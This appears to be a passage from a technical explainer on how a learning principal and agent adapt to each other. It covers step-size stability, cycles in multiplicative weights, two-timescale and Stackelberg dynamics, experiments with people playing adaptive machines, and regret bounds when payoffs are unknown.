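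Adding the two updates shows that each round multiplies the error x + u − θ by 1 − (η₁ + η₂). If only one side learns, with a step of 1.5, each round multiplies the error by −0.5, so after an issue that is one page short, the next three are off by a half, a quarter and an eighth of a page. If both sides use steps of 1.5, each round multiplies the error by −2, so the next three issues are two pages too long, four pages too short and eight pages too long. The error grows even though both players want the same thing and correct in the right direction, because each corrects the whole error as if the other would do nothing.

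The error shrinks only if the two step sizes add up to less than 2. Taking turns also works, because each update then multiplies the error by −0.5, so two updates leave a quarter of it.

Noise can cause large errors before the steps reach that limit. Suppose both sides see the same report of the error, with noise that has a standard deviation of one page. If only one side learns, with a step of 0.9, the newsletter's length varies around the right length with a long-run standard deviation of about 0.9 pages. If both sides learn with that step, they act like a single learner with a step of 1.8, and the standard deviation rises to 3 pages.

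Sparse feedback can help when the principal and agent learn at the same time. Suppose each corrects by 1.5 times the error, but the agent sees the error only in a random 10% of rounds. The mean squared error then falls by 37.5% per round on average, because the principal usually corrects alone. It would grow if the agent saw the error in more than 20% of rounds.

### Cycles and chaos in a simple game

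A similar problem affects multiplicative weights, a common no-regret method. The learner gives each option a probability, lowers the probabilities of options with high losses after each round, and rescales them all to add up to 1. One variant multiplies the probability of an option with loss L by 1 − εL, and the other by (1 − ε)^L, where ε is the step size. Both have the same regret guarantee if ε shrinks over time. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (Palaiopanos, Panageas and Piliouras, 2017) shows that the two variants can behave very differently if ε stays constant.

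In a congestion game, a player's loss from choosing an option depends on how many players choose it. Suppose the principal and the agent each pick one of two printers. Each loses 1 if they pick the same printer and ½ if they pick different ones, so they again have the same payoff.

With the second variant and ε = 1 − e^(−10), players who start with the same probabilities almost always end up in a cycle. Both choose the first printer with probability 14% in one round and 86% in the next, and they collide about 75% of the time, compared with 50% if they chose at random. In a related game where one printer costs 1.4 times as much, ε = 1 − e^(−40) makes play chaotic. There are cycles of every length and uncountably many starting points from which play never settles into a cycle.

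These examples need extreme step sizes. With ε = 1 − e^(−10), a cost difference of ½ divides an option's relative odds by 148 in one round. The cycle in the first game disappears once ε falls below about 0.9997. The players must also start with identical probabilities, because in both games any initial difference would grow until they used different printers. Two copies of the same program might well start out identical, though.

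The first variant converges in every congestion game, for any number of players and any constant steps that keep the multipliers positive. The proof uses a potential, a function that changes by the same amount as a player's cost whenever that player alone changes its choice. Palaiopanos and colleagues show that the expected potential falls in every round until play stops changing. If every option starts with a positive probability and the possible resting points are isolated, play converges to a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily an efficient one. Two players who start identical stay identical, so in the first game they end up choosing at random and colliding half the time.

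### Learning at different speeds

A more general remedy is for one side to move slowly enough for the other to keep up. The standard two-timescale condition lets both step sizes shrink, but makes the slow side's shrink faster:

η_slow(n)/η_fast(n) → 0 as n → ∞

Each step-size sequence must also meet the Robbins-Monro conditions. For example, the slow side can use steps of 1/n and the fast side steps of 1/n^(2/3). The slow side's step is then a tenth of the fast side's after 1,000 rounds and a hundredth after a million, so the slow side looks almost stationary to the fast side. The fast side must have a single best response that it reliably approaches whenever the slow side is held fixed, and the slow side's updates must converge when it faces those responses.

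Learning at different speeds is particularly useful when the principal's and agent's interests conflict. Let x be the gap between the principal's payment and its equilibrium level, and u the same gap for the agent's effort. A higher payment makes the agent work harder, but the principal cuts the payment when it sees more effort than it wants to pay for. Suppose the principal's gradient is x + 3u and the agent's is u − 3x. If both use a step size of 0.5, either would converge if the other didn't change. When both learn at once, they circle the equilibrium, and their distance from it grows by 58% per round.

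If both use the same step size, the best is 0.1, which reduces the distance by 5% per round. But if the agent keeps its step size of 0.5 and only the principal slows down, to 0.05, the distance falls by about 16% per round in the long run. *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality* (Chasnov, 2024) also gives an example in which circling learners converge faster when they learn at different speeds.

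Large steps can be unsafe even when one side learns faster than the other. In the newsletter example, steps of 1.5 and 0.6 add up to more than 2, so the error grows.

### The slower side can become the leader

When the players' payoffs differ, which player adapts more slowly can also determine where play ends up. In a Stackelberg game, the leader commits to an action and the follower gives its best response. The leader anticipates that response when choosing, whereas in a Nash equilibrium each player takes the other's action as given.

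*Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) studies how an organisation that trains a classifier interacts with people who adapt to that classifier. If a spam filter stays the same for months, spammers learn to get past it, and the filter's designers do best by anticipating how the spammers will adapt. If the designers retrain the filter every few hours and the spammers change their emails only once a week, the spammers do best by anticipating how the filter will change in response.

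In the model, the fast side makes a fixed number of updates after each update by the slow side. Under suitable conditions, play converges to the equilibrium in which the slow side leads. Leading isn't always an advantage. Zrnic and colleagues find that when the classifier uses logistic regression and people want to raise their scores, both sides prefer the people to lead.

An agent that rarely receives feedback may update slowly and so unintentionally become the leader. This matters less if payoffs are shared, because the best outcome for the leader is also the best for the follower. The pair of algorithms from Ananthakrishnan and colleagues also has a slow leader and a follower, because the principal rarely changes its policy and the assistant tracks it.

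To lead, the slow side must also judge each change by its results after the fast side has responded. If both sides follow their own gradients and treat the other's action as fixed, play can settle only where both gradients are zero. Changing the step sizes can affect whether play reaches such a point, but not where those points are.

### People playing adaptive machines

The experiments in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, which appeared in a journal in 2025, tested whether people judge their actions in this way. Twenty people took part in the first one. Each moved a cursor to choose a number h and tried to keep a bar on the screen as small as possible. The bar showed the person's cost, which also depended on a hidden number m chosen by the machine. The machine had a different cost and followed its gradient:

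m ← m − α(m − h)

Each person played two 40-second trials at each of seven step sizes α between 0 and 1, in random order. If the machine updated with every recorded sample, 60 times per second, it would close half the gap to h in about four seconds at α = 0.003 and in about 0.03 seconds at α = 0.3.

At α = 0, the experimenters held the machine at its Nash action of −0.2, and the person's best response was also −0.2. At α = 1, the machine copied the person, so m = h and the person's cost became 0.4h² − 0.16h + 0.096, which is lowest at h = 0.2. As α increased, the median actions shifted from the first outcome, where both actions are −0.2, to the second, where both are 0.2. At the slowest setting, the actions differed significantly from the second outcome but not the first, and the reverse was true at the fastest setting.

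The person's cost at the second outcome is 44% lower than at the first, while the machine's cost is the same at both. So the person gained from adapting more slowly than the machine, without being told that the machine was reacting. The endpoints are weaker evidence about joint learning than they appear, because the machine doesn't learn at α = 0 and only copies at α = 1. Also, with 20 people, finding no detectable difference from a predicted value doesn't show that the prediction is exact.

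The information people see also affects the outcome. *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game* (2024) reports the same shift as the machine adapts faster, from the Nash equilibrium to the outcome where the human leads. But when the display also showed the costs of nearby actions, play moved back toward the Nash equilibrium, probably because seeing those costs encourages people to treat the machine's current action as fixed.

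In two further experiments, each with 20 new participants, the machine used more sophisticated methods. The costs below are the values of the cost functions at the predicted outcomes.

| Machine's method | Predicted actions (person, machine) | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds its Nash action | −0.2, −0.2 | 0.144 | 0.02 |
| Follows its gradient very fast | 0.2, 0.2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
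| Estimates how the person responds to it | 0.28, 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Tests and adjusts its own response rule | 0, 0 | 0.096 | 0 |

In the last case, the machine responded immediately to the person but slowly changed the rule it used to respond. It tried two slightly different slopes for the rule in two 20-second trials, compared its costs, and moved the slope in the better direction. In theory, the slope should reach 5/11. If the machine plays m = (5/11)h, the person's cost is lowest at h = 0, where the machine's cost is also lowest. After ten iterations, the slopes still differed significantly from 5/11, but the machine's cost did not differ significantly from its minimum.

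The machine thus led the person through its choice of rule, without estimating what the person wanted. The rule is similar to the helper's response gain discussed earlier, except that here the machine used it for its own goal. The people were still minimising their own cost functions, so a person's sensible response to an agent is no evidence that the agent serves that person.

An agent can also model its principal's changing objective directly. *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* describes a robot controller that estimates a person's cost function while they work together. Ten people did a tracking task, actively for 60 seconds and passively for another 60. The robot's estimate of the weight they put on accuracy levelled off within about 15 seconds when they were active and dropped rapidly when they became passive. The robot's and the person's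 strategies were stable, though the task had only one clear objective.

Two learners that reach stable behavior together may still be unable to work with anyone else. *Nested Training for Mutual Adaptation in Human-AI Teaming*, presented by Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues in 2026, notes that agents that learn together often settle on hidden conventions that work only with their training partners. Training an agent with a varied set of fixed partners avoids this, but doesn't prepare it for a person who adapts to the agent.

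### When both payoffs are unknown

In those experiments, people could see their costs almost without noise. *Impact of Decentralized Learning on Player Utilities in Stackelberg Games* (Donahue, Immorlica and colleagues, 2024) instead studies two players who must learn their payoffs from noisy rewards. In each round, the leader chooses an action, and the follower sees it and responds. Each player sees only their own reward. A user is the leader when writing prompts for a chatbot and the follower when picking from a recommender's list.

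A natural benchmark is the payoff each player would get in the Stackelberg equilibrium if both knew the game's payoffs. But for any pair of algorithms, there is a game in which at least one player's regret against this benchmark grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T. In one example, the principal chooses between two requests and the agent between two replies. The table lists the principal's payoff first, and the agent's payoff in one cell may be either 0 or 0.02.

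| | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|
| **Request 1** | 0.6, 0.01 | 0.2, 0 or 0.02 |
| **Request 2** | 0.5, 0.6 | 0.4, 0.4 |

1. If the uncertain payoff is 0, the agent's best answer to request 1 is reply A. The principal should make request 1, and its benchmark is 0.6.
2. If the payoff is 0.02, the agent's best answer to request 1 is reply B, which gives the principal only 0.2. The principal should make request 2, and the agent's benchmark is 0.6.
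3. The noise in each reward has a standard deviation of 1. Even 1,000 observations of the uncertain payoff would leave a standard error of 0.03, so the players can't reliably tell the two cases apart in 1,000 rounds.
4. If they behave the same way in both cases, the principal loses at least 0.1 in the first case whenever it makes request 2. The agent loses at least 0.58 in the second case whenever the principal makes request 1. Whatever the mix of requests, one of them loses at least 0.085 per round on average in one of the cases.

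In a longer interaction, a smaller difference would cause the same problem. Haghtalab and colleagues showed in 2023 that a leader can approach its Stackelberg payoff in a fixed game as T goes to infinity. The two results are compatible because Donahue and colleagues require a bound that holds for every game at a given T.

They therefore propose a benchmark that tolerates small mistakes by the other player. For the leader, it is the lowest value, over all tolerances ε up to a chosen maximum γ, of

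max over a of [min over b in B_ε(a) of v₁(a, b)] + ε

where v₁ is the leader's payoff and B_ε(a) contains every reply to a that is within ε of the follower's best. The follower's benchmark similarly allows for any action that the leader might reasonably think is nearly best.

Both players can keep their regret against these benchmarks to order T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and no algorithms can make regret grow more slowly in every game. But the benchmarks can be very low, as in the second case above, where the agent's falls from 0.6 to 0.03. If the human were the follower, as with a recommender, they could have no regret by this measure and still get almost nothing.

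### Waiting for the other learner

The principal and agent also need to learn in the right order. Suppose a good reply to request 1 is worth 0.6 to the principal and 0.4 to the agent, and a bad reply is worth 0.2 and 0. For request 2, a good reply is worth 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad reply 0.4 and 0.2. Both do best with request 1 and a good reply.

While the agent is still trying each reply equally often, the principal earns an average of 0.4 from request 1 and 0.45 from request 2. If the principal commits to a request then, it will choose request 2. The agent soon learns to give good replies, but each player loses 0.1 per round forever. Both use a standard algorithm that would have worked against a fixed environment. Donahue and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the leader stops exploring before the follower does, and that the regret is linear even against the tolerant benchmarks.

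To avoid this problem, the leader can keep trying every action while the follower learns, and discard the rewards from that phase before it starts learning itself. In the example, the leader would then see payoffs of 0.6 and 0.5 and choose correctly. How long the leader has to wait depends on how fast the follower converges. Over T rounds, the main theorem requires the follower's replies to be within about T^(−1/3) of the best after a wait of order T^(2/3). Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is an error of 0.1 after 100 rounds when T is 1,000. The leader can then use a standard bandit algorithm, even if the follower's replies still change slightly.

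The T^(2/3) bound arises for the same reason as in the example where the assistant had to ask questions instead of writing reports. To find out which case they are in, the players must repeatedly try a combination of actions that is bad for both.

Regret falls to order √T if the players agree on which outcomes differ substantially, even if they disagree about which is better. Let L be the largest ratio between the change in one player's payoff and the change in the other's, over all pairs of outcomes. The leader's regret against the original Stackelberg benchmark is then of order L√T and the follower's of order L²√T, again ignoring logarithms and the numbers of actions. With shared payoffs, L is 1, and the leader can start learning immediately. In the table of requests and replies, L is 40, because a difference of 0.01 for the agent can mean a difference of 0.4 for the principal. At 1,000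 rounds, L√T is above 1,000, so the bound is uninformative. Regret of order √T is also possible without this condition if the benchmark allows for a player's own small mistakes as well as the other's.

### Conditions and remedies

| Condition | What breaks | What restores the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Both sides correct the same error with large steps | The error grows, even with a shared payoff | Keep the sum of the steps below 2 in the newsletter example, or take turns |
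| Identical learners use the (1 − ε)^C variant of multiplicative weights with a very large constant step | Play cycles or becomes chaotic | Use smaller steps or the 1 − εC variant |
| Interests conflict and both sides react strongly | Play circles outward from the equilibrium | Slow down one side, or both |
| One side adapts much faster and the slower side anticipates it | Play may settle at a Stackelberg equilibrium instead of Nash | Choose which side is slow according to whose equilibrium is wanted |
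| The leader commits while the follower is still exploring | Both can have linear regret | The leader waits and discards its early rewards |
| Payoffs are unknown and differ, and the benchmark is the Stackelberg payoff | At least one player has linear regret in the worst case | Use a tolerant benchmark, with regret of order T^(2/3), or require the players to agree on which outcomes differ, with regret of order √T |
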